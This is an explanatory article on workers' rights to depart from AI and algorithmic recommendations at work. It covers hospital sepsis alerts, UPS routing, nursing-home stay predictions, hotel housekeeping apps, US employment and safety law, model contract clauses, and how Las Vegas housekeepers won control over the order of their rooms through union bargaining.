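# Workers' rights to override AI recommendations on the job

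## What does it mean for a worker to override an AI recommendation?

Many employers now use software to advise workers and to direct or evaluate their work. Hospital systems flag patients who may be deteriorating, and hotel apps set the order in which housekeepers clean rooms. A worker overrides such a system when she decides to do something other than what it recommends or instructs. A right to override is a rule, enforceable against the employer, that lets her do so without punishment. It can come from an individual contract, a union contract, or a statute.

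Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. She had just arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who supervises the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart examined the patient and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough, and he warned that the usual large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered a different treatment, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*.

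Before room-management programs came in, hotel housekeepers got a list of rooms on a clipboard and chose the order themselves. UNITE HERE, the largest hospitality union in the United States, asked more than a hundred housekeepers to record the assignments the programs gave them. One had eleven rooms on two floors, and the program's sequence made her alternate between the floors four times and change wings another three times, according to the union's statement to a Senate forum on AI (UNITE HERE, 2023). Housekeepers make these trips pushing carts that weigh several hundred pounds.

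### When advice becomes an instruction

A recommendation leaves the choice with the person who receives it. A sepsis flag, for example, is on its own a reason to look at the patient. Employers expect workers to carry out an instruction, such as the next room on a housekeeper's list. An automated decision takes effect without anyone carrying it out. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's research service, mentions the automated cancellation of shifts based on performance scores. A worker can decline a recommendation or an instruction before anything happens, but she can stop or reverse an automated decision only if she learns of it in time.

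These labels tell us less than they seem to, because an employer can turn advice into an instruction without changing the software. IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that Hart's hospital did this through a protocol that called for a large dose of fluid as soon as the flag appeared. The supervising nurse told Hart to follow it. The hospital, which would not discuss the case, told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams." That may be a fair description of the flag, but it does not describe the order Hart received.

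Counting departures can have a similar effect. ORION, the routing system of the delivery company UPS, sets the order of stops for about 50,000 drivers. Chiappinelli's *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation*, published in a magazine of the mapping-software company Esri, is an interview with Jack Levis, the UPS director who championed ORION. Levis says UPS measures drivers on things they can control, including "Are you overriding the system?" His reason is that ORION may route a driver past three deliveries because stopping would add more time later in the day, and he believes people cannot work through trade-offs of that kind. On this view, a driver who leaves the route whenever it looks wrong loses part of the savings.

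Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group inside the drivers' union, objected in *Meet ORION* (2014) that the system could not account for weather, closed roads or bulky packages that drivers have to unload early to make room to move inside the truck. According to the group, drivers could leave the route if necessary, but the company's target was 85 percent adherence, and managers called in and harassed those who fell short. This is a critic's account from the early days of the system. If it is accurate, drivers could override the route only to a limited extent before facing pressure from managers.

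Adherence targets can be much tighter than that. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, has used the nH Predict algorithm to estimate how long a patient will need nursing home care. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes internal documents obtained by the health news outlet STAT. In 2022 the company told its case managers to keep stays within 3 percent of the projected length. In 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1 percent, which is less than five hours on a projected stay of 20 days. Case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

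naviHealth's spokesperson gave a different picture in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*: the company did not use the tool to make coverage decisions, and the predictions "are estimates only." Patients' families are suing. The claim that the companies used the algorithm to deny care was still an allegation when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026) ruled on a dispute over evidence. Whatever the court decides about coverage, a number can be an estimate in the company's public statements and an order to the employee who will lose her job for missing it.

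UNITE HERE's statement distinguishes "algorithmic management", in which a machine issues a series of orders that the worker has to follow, from "algorithmic guidance", in which it makes suggestions that she is free to override or modify using her knowledge of the situation, the workflow and her own physical limits. Researchers generally use "algorithmic management" more broadly, for any software that assigns, schedules, monitors or evaluates work, whether or not the worker may depart from it. The union's narrower definition is useful because it bases the distinction on the employer's rules and settings. Outside vendors sell the housekeeping programs, but UNITE HERE attributes the bad room sequences to managers' choices about how to configure them. The same program could serve as guidance in one hotel and as management in another. The union also asserts that a worker's knowledge of the situation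 will "almost always" produce better outcomes. Levis would dispute that claim, but the distinction does not depend on it.

### Advised, directed or judged

Hart was using a system's advice about his patient, whereas the software directed the housekeeper's own work. Software can also evaluate a person by scoring her performance or ranking her job application. She can't override the output because it goes to somebody else. She is helped instead by human review, the right of a person affected by an automated decision to have a human reconsider it. The right to override mainly concerns workers whom software advises or directs.

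Both differ from human oversight, which is a legal duty to have an automated system supervised by a competent person who can intervene. American bills often use the phrase "human in the loop" without distinguishing these ideas. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) separates bills that call for "simple human review" from "worker-in-command" bills, many of which let workers "reject, modify, and override" the machine. Khan warns that a business can use even a cursory review as an escape clause. The two kinds of protection also depend on each other. A patient or job applicant gains little from a human reviewer who will be disciplined for disagreeing with the software.

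One worker can be in several of these positions at once. ORION directs a UPS driver's day, and how closely the driver followed it then becomes a measure of performance. An early version of SB 1011, a California bill on critical infrastructure, would have prohibited performance metrics that may pressure workers into accepting a model's recommendations. Khan notes that a later version dropped that language, though it would still give workers "unimpeded authority" to override.

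Much everyday AI use raises no such issue. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports a survey in which workers used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid only 5 percent. The 66 percent figure does not distinguish good outputs from unchecked ones. A worker who asks a chatbot for a draft and then rewrites it rarely needs legal protection. The right to override matters when the employer has chosen the system and expects workers to follow its output.

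### How many workers software directs

The best-known American figure comes from a July 2024 survey of 1,273 workers by the researcher Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, in which about 40 percent said that automated systems assigned their schedules or tasks at least some of the time (*Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, Equitable Growth, 2024). About 15 percent said that their tasks were always assigned this way. Black and Hispanic workers reported automated scheduling more often (52 and 46 percent) than White workers (30 percent), a gap that Hertel-Fernandez attributes to the occupations and industries in which they work.

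Newer European surveys, including the Joint Research Centre's survey of every EU member state, give lower figures. *A new world of work*, from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, gives even lower figures for scheduling and tasks.

| Survey | Workers asked | Software allocates schedules | Software allocates tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equitable Growth, 2024 | United States | 34% | 32% |
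| Joint Research Centre, 2024–25 | European Union | 24% | 21% |
| Eurofound, 2024 | Europe | 10% | 16% |

Part of the difference between the figures probably comes from wording. Eurofound counts workers for whom a computer program does the allocating "to a large or some extent", while the American figures include anyone who experiences it some of the time. All three depend on what workers believe about their workplaces, and workers can miss software that runs in the background or suspect software that isn't there. Within the EU, the Joint Research Centre found this kind of direction most common in transport, with high levels also in health care and manufacturing.

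The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90 percent said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 percent, and the figure for Japan was 40 percent. These figures count firms, so a company with one scheduling tool in one department counts the same as a warehouse run entirely by software. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition, which includes tools that only collect data and tools that contain no AI. For software that gives instructions, the figures are 90 percent in the United States, 69 percent in the four European countries and 25 percent in Japan. None of these figures show how many workers may rearrange the task list they are given.

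### What a working right needs

A right to override needs four things to work: permission to depart from the system, an override control, protection from retaliation, and a remedy. The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill on health care workers that has not become law, shows how a statute might provide most of them. Hart's case shows what each would mean on a ward.

Permission to override has to specify whose judgment counts, and when. Under the bill, a health care professional could override an output if she judged at the time that doing so was appropriate for the patient and within her scope of practice. She would not have to prove later that she had been right. Hart had no rule this clear. The hospital says it respects its staff's judgment, but the protocol and his supervisor both contradicted his. Under his scope of practice, he could decline to give the fluids, but only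 a physician could order something else in their place.

An override control is a technical means of departing from a recommendation, such as a button, an editable field or a setting. Hart could withhold the fluids without one by not starting them, but he would have needed one to change the record. If a nurse can enter "dialysis patient" and cancel the protocol, the same alert will not lead the next nurse to start the fluids. The control matters more for a housekeeper, because if her app does not let her reorder the list, she may have no practical way to use her permission to depart from it. The Senate bill addresses this indirectly by requiring employers to allow overrides "in a timely manner" and to train staff in how to make them.

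Retaliation means dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment of a worker for using a right. The retaliation that the U.S. Senate bill would forbid includes worse schedules, poor performance reviews and retaliatory investigations. The bill would still let employers study how well the system performs, but with narrow exceptions they could not share data on how often an identifiable professional departs from it. Scientific American does not report that anyone disciplined Hart, but it does say his objection came across as defiance at the time. Without the physician, the episode would have remained a nurse's refusal of a direct order.

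The last element is the remedy, which is what the worker can obtain after the employer breaks the rule. It might be reinstatement, back pay or the removal of a warning from her file, and someone must have the power to order it. Under the bill, a worker could complain to the Secretary of Labor, who could investigate and fine the employer. Hart found a way out that day because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

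In a unionized workplace, the remedy usually comes from the collective agreement, a binding contract between the union and the employer on pay and working conditions. If the employer breaches it, for example by disciplining a nurse for an override the agreement allows, the union can file a grievance, a formal complaint that moves up through the levels of management. If managers do not resolve it, the case goes to arbitration, where a neutral person hears both sides and issues a binding ruling.

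All this helps only if the agreement has a relevant clause. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) reports on a survey of 1,634 American union members in early 2025. About 38 percent said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, most often a duty to notify workers, and 42 percent did not know whether it had any. The survey listed six kinds of provision, none of which was a right to depart from an automated instruction. The closest was a right to dispute decisions made with tracking data, which helps workers whom the software has evaluated. Workers without a union have no grievance procedure of this kind and must rely on statutes or on terms they negotiated themselves.

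## Can an employer punish a worker who ignores the system, and can an individual contract prevent it?

In most American workplaces, an employer can punish a worker for ignoring software. The employer chose the system and told staff to follow it, so ignoring it is much like refusing a supervisor's order. Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy noted in November 2025 that no federal legislation explicitly regulated AI in workplaces. Workers who override software therefore depend on general employment law, much of which courts and agencies developed in disputes about foremen, trucks and machinery.

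In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey described the traditional rule of employment at will, under which either side can end the job with or without cause if there is no employment contract. A hotel can dismiss an at-will housekeeper for cleaning the rooms in her own order, or without giving a reason, unless an exception applies.

Some workers have contracts or collective agreements that allow dismissal only for just cause, meaning a fair reason that the employer can prove. Even these workers risk punishment if they ignore an instruction, because refusing an order is insubordination, which arbitrators generally accept as a reason for discipline.

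### Obey now, grieve later

A worker who thinks an order breaches the union contract usually has to carry it out first and complain afterwards, a rule arbitrators call "obey now, grieve later." Letter Carrier Connection, a website for postal workers, quotes a 1944 award involving Ford and the United Auto Workers, in which the arbitrator wrote that an industrial plant "is not a debating society." According to the site, management can base a charge of insubordination on the refusal alone, without showing that the order was valid. The New York Court of Appeals applied the rule to a public employee who had refused overtime, saying that such a worker must obey even if he has "substantial reason to believe that the order violates the agreement."

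The main exception concerns safety. In UFT's *Insubordination*, New York City's teachers' union tells members that they may disobey an order if obeying would endanger their health, put them or others in real danger, or break the law. Railroad arbitrators recognize "genuine health or safety concerns" as a rare exception, according to SMART's *Yardmaster Department Awards*, a rail union's collection of rulings. The exception for illegal orders can be narrow. In FLRA's *VA Medical Center and AFGE Local 2386* (1990), the arbitrator upheld a veterans' hospital's reprimand because the order was not a case of "flagrant and obvious illegality," even if its legality could reasonably be debated.

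Under this rule, a union housekeeper has to follow the app's sequence, pushing the cart back and forth between floors, and file a grievance later. She might win, but she will already have done the extra walking. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, would have had a better argument for disobeying, because the danger was immediate and to another person. The UFT also advises members to speak to their union representative before disobeying any directive, which is hard to do in an emergency department.

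In Germany, by contrast, section 106 of the Trade Regulation Act lets an employer decide the content, place and time of work only within the limits of the contract and after fairly weighing the worker's interests. In 2017 the Federal Labor Court held that an employee does not have to follow an unfair instruction, even while waiting for a court to rule on it. But if the court later finds the instruction fair, the refusal was a breach of contract.

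### Refusing dangerous work

In June 1974 a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool appliance plant in Ohio fell to his death through a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. Twelve days later a foreman told two of the dead man's colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, to work on an old section of the screen. When they refused, the company made them clock out, withheld pay for the remaining six hours of the shift, and put written reprimands in their files. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the federal regulation their case depended on, 29 CFR 1977.12.

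The regulation protects a worker from retaliation for refusing a task, but she has to meet five conditions. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, listed them for investigators at OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency:

- She reasonably fears death or serious injury.
- She refuses in good faith.
- She has no reasonable alternative.
- She has too little time to get the danger removed through the usual legal channels, such as an OSHA inspection.
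- Where possible, she has asked the employer to fix the problem and failed.

Most overrides would fail this test. Hart feared for his patient, while the regulation covers a worker who would be "subjecting himself" to the danger. The housekeeper's extra trips may injure her back over the years, but she has time to call an inspector. A delivery driver whose software sends him down a flooded road comes closer to passing, but OSHA's investigators ask whether he could easily have done the same task more safely. If he could have taken another street, he had an alternative to refusing. The regulation protects people who stop work, whereas someone who overrides software usually keeps working in a different way.

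Even a worker who meets the conditions has limited protection. The regulation does not require the employer to pay her for the time she does not work, and the Supreme Court left open whether Whirlpool had to pay Deemer and Cornwell for their lost hours. The Court also warned that a worker who relies on the regulation risks being fired if a judge later finds that she acted unreasonably. If her employer retaliates, she has 30 days to complain to OSHA.

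Some workers lost because OSHA misapplied its own test. One man refused to operate a forklift, saying he had never been trained on it, and his employer fired him about ten minutes later. OSHA dismissed his complaint because he had not contacted the agency, without checking whether he had time to do so. Garrahan told investigators to stop making this mistake. OSHA closed 165 complaints in fiscal year 2014 and 138 in fiscal year 2015 because it judged the refusals unprotected. These were about 4 percent and 3 percent, respectively, of the complaints of this type that it closed administratively.

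Garrahan also reminded staff that raising a safety concern is itself protected. A housekeeper who reports that the room sequence is hurting her therefore has some protection for the report, even if she has none for changing the order. Workers have less protection when the software is enforcing a safety rule. An employer can ordinarily discipline a worker who enters an area that the system has told him to stay out of while a machine is running, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee refusal to comply with safety rules*.

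OSHA also enforces more than twenty whistleblower laws, and some give particular workers wider rights to refuse. According to OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, seamen and commercial truck drivers can refuse because of a danger to themselves or to the public. For truck drivers, however, the danger has to come from the condition of the vehicle, unless driving would break a federal safety rule, so refusing a bad route over good roads would not qualify on either ground.

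### Acting with other workers

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they engage in "concerted activities" for mutual aid or protection, whether or not they have a union. A union contract can make one worker's refusal count as concerted. James Brown, who hauled garbage in Detroit, refused to drive a truck because he believed its brakes were faulty, and his employer fired him. His union's agreement let drivers refuse unsafe vehicles. In 1984, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Brown had acted in concert with his colleagues, even though he was alone and never mentioned the agreement, because he was asserting a right they had won together.

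Kenneth Prill also lost his job after refusing to drive a truck he considered unsafe, but he had no union contract. In *Meyers Industries* (1984), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that Prill had acted only for himself and that his employer had not violated the Act. Brown's union contract did not guarantee him protection either. The Supreme Court sent his case back for a decision on whether his refusal, though concerted, was also protected. His union had already declined to pursue his grievance, which it found to have no merit.

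A housekeeper who reorders her rooms because the sequence tires her is in Prill's position unless her union has won a clause about the software. She can improve her case by involving others. Under its 2023 Miller Plastic Products ruling, announced in *Board Returns to Totality of Circumstances Test for Determining Concerted Activity*, the Board considers all the circumstances when deciding whether one worker was trying to start group action. But a purely personal objection is still unprotected. In May 2026 the Board upheld a finding that GE Appliances could fire an employee who had resisted mandatory overtime, according to a Bloomberg Law case note (2026).

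The Act protects workers who protest together or walk out, but the Board has long denied protection to those who stay on the job and choose which orders to follow. Ten housekeepers could complain about the app or strike over it, but if they agreed to ignore it and kept cleaning, the hotel could probably discipline all of them.

### When the law already requires professional judgment

Most states also limit dismissal when it violates public policy. For example, an employer can't lawfully fire an employee for refusing to commit perjury. Professionals have argued that this limit should also protect them from being fired for using their own judgment, because the state licensed them to use it.

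Pauline Kirk, a charge nurse in Missouri, concluded that a patient had toxic shock syndrome and would die without treatment. The doctor did not order the antibiotics she expected. She raised this with her director of nursing, who told her to "document, report the facts and stay out of it." Kirk then went to the chief of medical staff, but the patient later died. The hospital fired Kirk, saying she had made untrue statements about it. In *Kirk v. Mercy Hosp. Tri-County* (1993), the Missouri Court of Appeals held that the state's nursing law expressed a clear public policy that she should not "stay out" of a dying patient's improper treatment. The court sent the case back for a trial on why the hospital had really fired her.

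Grace Pierce, the physician in the New Jersey case, objected to developing a children's diarrhea medicine that contained saccharin. She acknowledged that the danger was debatable and that her supervisor was entitled to his own view. The court assumed that the dispute had led to the loss of her job, but still ruled against her. Its opinion also described a Colorado case in which a nurse refused to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for patients. The nurse lost because the Colorado court found the general principles in the nurse-licensing law insufficient to support her claim. *RN files wrongful termination lawsuit over telemedicine rules* reports that an Ohio nurse more recently lost a similar claim after a dispute over sending a nursing home resident to hospital.

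The line between these cases is hard to draw, but disagreement with software will often fall on the employer's side. The employer can point to the system's output, and perhaps to a protocol that physicians approved, as evidence that the question was debatable. Hart's refusal resembles Kirk's, since he could see the dialysis catheter and a physician agreed that the patient needed something else. Acuity scores rate how much nursing care patients need, and a charge nurse who calls in more staff than the score supports looks more like the nurse in Colorado. A housekeeper has no licensing law to cite.

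Texas gives nurses firmer protection. Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Protection for Refusal to Engage in Certain Conduct*, a nurse may refuse an act that would violate the nursing law or give grounds for reporting her to the licensing board, as long as she states that reason when she refuses. No contract can take this right away, and a nurse who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, according to the Texas Nurses Association's *Texas Patient Advocacy and Whistleblower Protections*. The law does not mention software, but it covers the act regardless of who or what recommended it.

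An employer does not violate this law by retaliating against a nurse if a peer review committee decides that the act she refused would not have broken the rules. The law therefore leaves many sensible overrides unprotected. Following a sepsis alert might be second-best care for a particular patient without being misconduct, and a nurse who declined to follow it would have no protection.

### What an individual contract can do

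A contract can protect judgment that no statute covers. Employed physicians have the most experience with such terms, because hospitals can put pressure on them through budgets and targets. The American Medical Association's *Why professional judgment needs to be in your employment contract* recommends a clause that preserves the physician's "unfettered right to advocate for patients" and to exercise professional judgment. It explains that employees in most states owe their employer a legal duty of loyalty, so the contract should state that a doctor's duty to patients comes first. The association's *Follow principles in 6 key areas to protect employed physicians* adds that employers should not retaliate against physicians for asserting independent medical judgment, or treat doing so as a breach of the agreement.

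A clause that allows termination without cause can undo much of this protection. The model physician-hospital agreement in the American Medical Association's *Demystifying employment contracts* (2019) lets either side end the contract without cause on 90 days' notice, "except as otherwise provided." A hospital that dislikes a doctor's overrides can give notice without explanation. If the contract also forbids retaliation, the doctor can argue that this is one of the exceptions, but she then has to prove why the hospital let her go.

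State law sometimes helps. Many states restrict the corporate practice of medicine, barring businesses from practicing medicine or controlling physicians' clinical decisions, though the details vary widely. The Tennessee Code (2019) allows certain community health centers to employ a physician only if the contract or job description contains language that does not restrict the physician's independent judgment in diagnosing and treating patients. A rule like this gives a physician a reason to ask for the clause, but it does little for nurses or for a physician whose complaint is about appointment-scheduling software.

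A fuller clause, for a physician whose hospital uses a clinical decision support system (software that provides patient-specific alerts, scores or recommendations), might read as follows:

> 1. The Physician may depart from any recommendation or instruction that software produces if, in the Physician's honest professional judgment at the time, following it would be unsafe or inappropriate for the patient.
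> 2. The Hospital shall provide a practical way to depart from the output and record the reason.
> 3. The Hospital shall not dismiss, discipline, or reduce the pay or hours of the Physician because of such a departure, or use the number of departures to evaluate performance.
> 4. The Hospital may end this agreement only for just cause. A departure that paragraph 1 permits does not count as just cause.
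> 5. An arbitrator shall decide any dispute under this clause and may order reinstatement and back pay.

Paragraph 1 gives permission to override instructions as well as recommendations, because a hospital can turn a recommendation into an instruction with a protocol, as Hart's did. The words "honest" and "at the time" address the problem in James Brown's case. His agreement protected drivers unless a refusal was "unjustified," and his employer argued that the truck had to actually be unsafe. Under the model clause, a physician who makes a reasonable decision that turns out badly is still protected from her employer, though her licensing board can act if she was incompetent.

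Paragraph 2 requires an override control. Paragraph 3 forbids retaliation, including when a manager counts a worker's overrides and lowers their performance rating because of them. It still lets the hospital review whether a particular decision was good medicine.

Paragraph 4 removes the 90-day exit and requires the hospital to prove its reason for a dismissal. This is probably the hardest part to obtain, because it restricts every dismissal, not just those that follow an override. Paragraph 5 provides the remedy. Courts usually award money for a broken employment contract and seldom order an employer to take someone back, so the contract must include the power to reinstate.

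### Who can get such a clause

Few workers can negotiate terms like these alone. A surgeon in a scarce specialty may be able to, because the hospital would lose revenue if she went elsewhere. Seniority does not guarantee such terms. Pierce headed one of three major sections of a drug company's medical research department, and she had signed no contract except a secrecy agreement.

Physicians who do have contracts often accept poor ones. In the American Medical Association's *It's not just your physician employment contract*, the lawyer Elizabeth Snelson says she has seen many highly educated doctors sign agreements containing "horrible stuff" that they did not understand. Some believed they had settled the matter by talking with the employer. She warns that only the written contract counts, a warning that applies equally to a manager's assurance that a new system is "just advisory."

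Housekeepers and warehouse workers generally have to accept an employer's standard terms or look for another job. In Brown's case, the Supreme Court quoted its own 1937 description of a worker without a union as "helpless in dealing with an employer." Some workers with rare skills are clearly not helpless today, but most workers whom software directs hour by hour are easier to replace than a surgeon. Their realistic routes to protection are a collective agreement or a statute.

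### Pilots and truck drivers

Two federal transportation rules let workers make the final decision even if they haven't bargained for that right. One is 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, under which the pilot is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break the flight rules as far as necessary, but must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report if it asks for one.

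The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) requires a pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance in an emergency to notify controllers as soon as possible and get a new clearance. This duty addresses a common worry that an override will surprise everyone who was relying on the plan. The pilot acts first and explains afterwards, the reverse of "obey now, grieve later." The rule gives her the decision in the cockpit, but it does not forbid her airline to punish her for it, which is a matter for other laws.

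The truck drivers' rule, 49 CFR 390.6, bans punishing drivers for safety objections. The federal trucking regulator, FMCSA, created it in *Prohibiting Coercion of Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers* (2015). FMCSA's *FAQs* (2026) describe a typical violation: someone asks the driver to do a task that would break a safety regulation, the driver objects and explains why, and the other party threatens or punishes him. A threat is enough, even if nobody carries it out. The ban covers shippers, receivers and brokers as well as the driver's employer, and the forbidden penalties include firing him, cutting his miles and giving him worse routes. He has 90 days to file a written complaint.

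The regulator's examples include forcing a driver to work when he is too tired to drive safely and scheduling runs that would require him to speed. It should make no difference whether a dispatcher or a program drew up the schedule. If an app assigns a delivery that a driver can make on time only by speeding, he can message the dispatcher that the run would break the speed rule and keep a copy. If the company then gives him fewer loads for refusing, he has evidence for a complaint.

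The rule works because the driver can cite a specific regulation that the instruction would make him break. A UPS driver who thinks the company's routing system has put his stops in a bad order usually has no such regulation to cite, so the company can insist that he follow the route.

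## How did Las Vegas housekeepers regain control over the order of their rooms?

Las Vegas housekeepers regained control over the order of their rooms through their union, Culinary Workers Union Local 226, the UNITE HERE affiliate for some 60,000 hotel workers in Las Vegas and Reno. In late 2022 the union reached agreements with major employers on the Strip, and housekeepers at those hotels may now clean their assigned rooms in the order they think best. No statute required this. The union first won a general right to negotiate over new technology and then, over about three years of meetings, got hotels to change how they ran one app.

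### From a clipboard to HotSOS

Elsa Roldan, a 64-year-old housekeeper on the Strip, used to check off rooms on a clipboard as she worked down a hallway. In 2019 her hotel began using HotSOS Housekeeping, an app from the travel technology company Amadeus. According to Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*, the app's algorithm ranks the rooms to clean using guest checkouts, early check-in requests and VIP status. When Roldan finishes a room, she logs it on her phone and looks up the next one.

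The ranking is useful when a guest is waiting in the lobby, because the hotel wants that guest's room cleaned first and a housekeeper two floors away can't know that. But the app gave little weight to the time and effort it took her to get there. Roldan pushed her cart onto crowded elevators to reach checkouts and sometimes spent 20 minutes traveling through the hotel, time she would otherwise have used for a bathroom break or to drink a protein shake for lunch.

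### What a bad sequence costs

The eleven-room assignment that UNITE HERE described to the Senate had five rooms on one floor and six on another. The software's order made the housekeeper change floors four times, though finishing one floor before starting the next would have required only one change. The union picked this example from housekeepers' logs and did not name the hotel or the city. The example shows that the software can produce such sequences, but not how often it does.

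The order of rooms matters even when they are all on one hallway. When a guest checks out, the housekeeper changes all the linen and deep-cleans the room. A "stayover," where the guest remains another night, rarely needs either. Housekeepers who choose their own order usually alternate between checkouts and stayovers so their muscles can recover after each checkout. UNITE HERE told a Senate committee in October 2025 that, in some of the logs, the program had put the checkouts at the start of the shift.

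*Charting the Automation of Hospitality* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023), a literature review led by Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that an app, too, could mix heavy and light rooms, reduce travel and place the last room before lunch near the break room. The physical harm comes from ranking rooms only by how soon the hotel wants them back.

### The right to bargain came first

A similar app had already caused trouble at Marriott hotels in five cities. Vanian reported in *How Unions Are Pushing Back Against the Rise of Workplace Technology* (2019) that housekeepers went back and forth between floors while ignoring messy rooms nearby, and worried that managers would discipline them for finishing late.

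In 2018, UNITE HERE contracts covering nearly 100,000 hotel workers were due to expire. The union asked for "midcycle bargaining," a duty to negotiate over new technology while a contract is still running, rather than fighting over one app at a time. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) says the union won terms that require management to give up to six months' notice, explain what the technology does, and negotiate before introducing it. The terms cover technology that changes jobs as well as technology that replaces them, which was important for housekeepers because HotSOS changed their jobs without eliminating them.

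Employers resisted. Before the Las Vegas contracts expired, 25,000 union members voted by 99 percent to authorize a strike, and UNITE HERE listed technology and a study of housekeeping workload among the open issues. D. Taylor, then the union's president, recalled that technology was the last issue settled both in Las Vegas and at Marriott. Marriott's workers did go on strike, and their new contract required 165 days' notice. Marriott told Vanian that it had since changed its app to give employees more control over their daily assignments.

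These contracts gave the housekeeper's union a way to raise the matter before the next round of contract talks, but they did not yet let her override anything. The 2018 Las Vegas deals ran for five years, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Steve Swirsky Quoted in Marriott, Other Hotel Deals to Follow Vegas Pattern*. Without the new process, the union might have had to wait until 2023 to bargain over an app that Roldan's hotel adopted in 2019. Proof News does not report whether her employer gave the required notice.

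### A dozen meetings

The union took its complaints about HotSOS to the biggest Strip employers in 2019. Housekeepers went to about a dozen meetings with management to describe working with the app, and they gathered their own data on how it directed them. Ted Pappageorge, the union's secretary-treasurer, told Proof News that the housekeepers showed one company it was "losing efficiency" by sending them all over the hotel.

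Lost time was a good argument to choose, because a manager may regard tiredness as part of the job, but the hotel pays for every minute a housekeeper waits for an elevator and gets no clean room in return. Even so, the talks lasted until late 2022. The pandemic took up part of that time. Most hotels closed at first, and many reopened with more tracking software than before, according to the Carnegie Mellon-led review.

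Pappageorge declined to name the hotels involved, but the union's newsletters describe a multiyear fight with MGM Resorts. The union later signed HotSOS agreements with the other casino resorts that employ its members, according to Proof News. Together they make up most of the resorts on the Strip and downtown.

The agreements let housekeepers choose the order of their assigned rooms, and Roldan says they can also clean a vacant room that is not on their list. The employers also agreed to use a software feature that mostly keeps each housekeeper near her station, the part of the hotel where she works. Housekeepers needed both terms, because choosing the order would not spare a housekeeper a long walk if her fourteen rooms were scattered across a resort, and if she had to follow the app, she might still get all her checkouts first even on her own hallway.

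### How the agreements measure up

A right to override needs permission, an override control, protection from retaliation, and a remedy. The Las Vegas agreements, as Proof News describes them, give broad permission. A housekeeper can rely on her own judgment about the best order for cleaning rooms, whereas the federal rule on refusing dangerous work would require her to fear death or serious injury.

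A housekeeper needs an override control less than a nurse does, because she can walk to a different room. But she still has to log her work, so the app must accept rooms out of sequence. She must also be able to see her whole list, because she can't plan a route through rooms she doesn't know about. Harrison describes an app that gave housekeepers one room at a time.

Proof News does not quote the clause or mention a specific ban on retaliation. The permission gives some protection by itself, since a manager can't easily call a housekeeper insubordinate for doing what the agreement allows. It also strengthens her position under federal labor law because, like James Brown, the Detroit driver who refused to take out a truck with bad brakes, she would be asserting a right that she and her colleagues had won together. If a supervisor orders her to a particular room, however, she is probably still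 safest going there and filing a grievance afterwards.

Disputes over the agreements would normally go to arbitration, which UNITE HERE has used successfully in other cases involving technology. When casinos installed automated drink dispensers, cocktail servers documented the bartending work they were still doing. Harrison says they won the largest arbitration awards in the union's history, but mentions no similar ruling on room order. The hotels may be keeping to the agreements, or perhaps nobody has yet taken a dispute to arbitration.

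### How it works during a shift

Researchers have watched housekeepers use a similar right at another hotel. In May 2023 a team led by Carnegie Mellon spent three days at a unionized West Coast hotel and interviewed 60 people, including 37 housekeepers. In *Working Together*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025) call the hotel's app "UpKeep" to conceal the vendor, so the app may or may not be HotSOS.

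The Las Vegas union contract guarantees housekeepers the right to choose the order in which they clean rooms, but the app has no feature for this. So the hotel gives every room the same priority, and a housekeeper presses "come back later", a button meant for another purpose, until the room she wants appears. At most other hotels, the same app enforces its sequence.

Housekeepers choose the order of most rooms, but supervisors still require them to clean high-priority VIP rooms, where speed matters most to the hotel, as the app assigns them. Housekeepers must also log each room as they finish it. When the researchers asked a group of housekeepers whether they sometimes cleaned several rooms and logged them all later, they laughed and said yes, but added that supervisors reprimand them for it. Logging rooms in batches saves housekeepers time, but the front desk then doesn't know when a room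 is ready for a waiting guest.

The hotel also relies on a person to hand out extra rooms during the day. The researchers watched a dispatcher they call Dana replace rooms whose guests did not want service. She knew all 38 housekeepers on shift by voice and remembered their seniority and sections. One housekeeper ran down the hall to check a replacement room while still on the phone, found a "do not disturb" sign, and had to ask for another. Several workers complained that this process was slow. Dana had one monitor and a constantly ringing phone, so some of the delay may have been cheap to fix.

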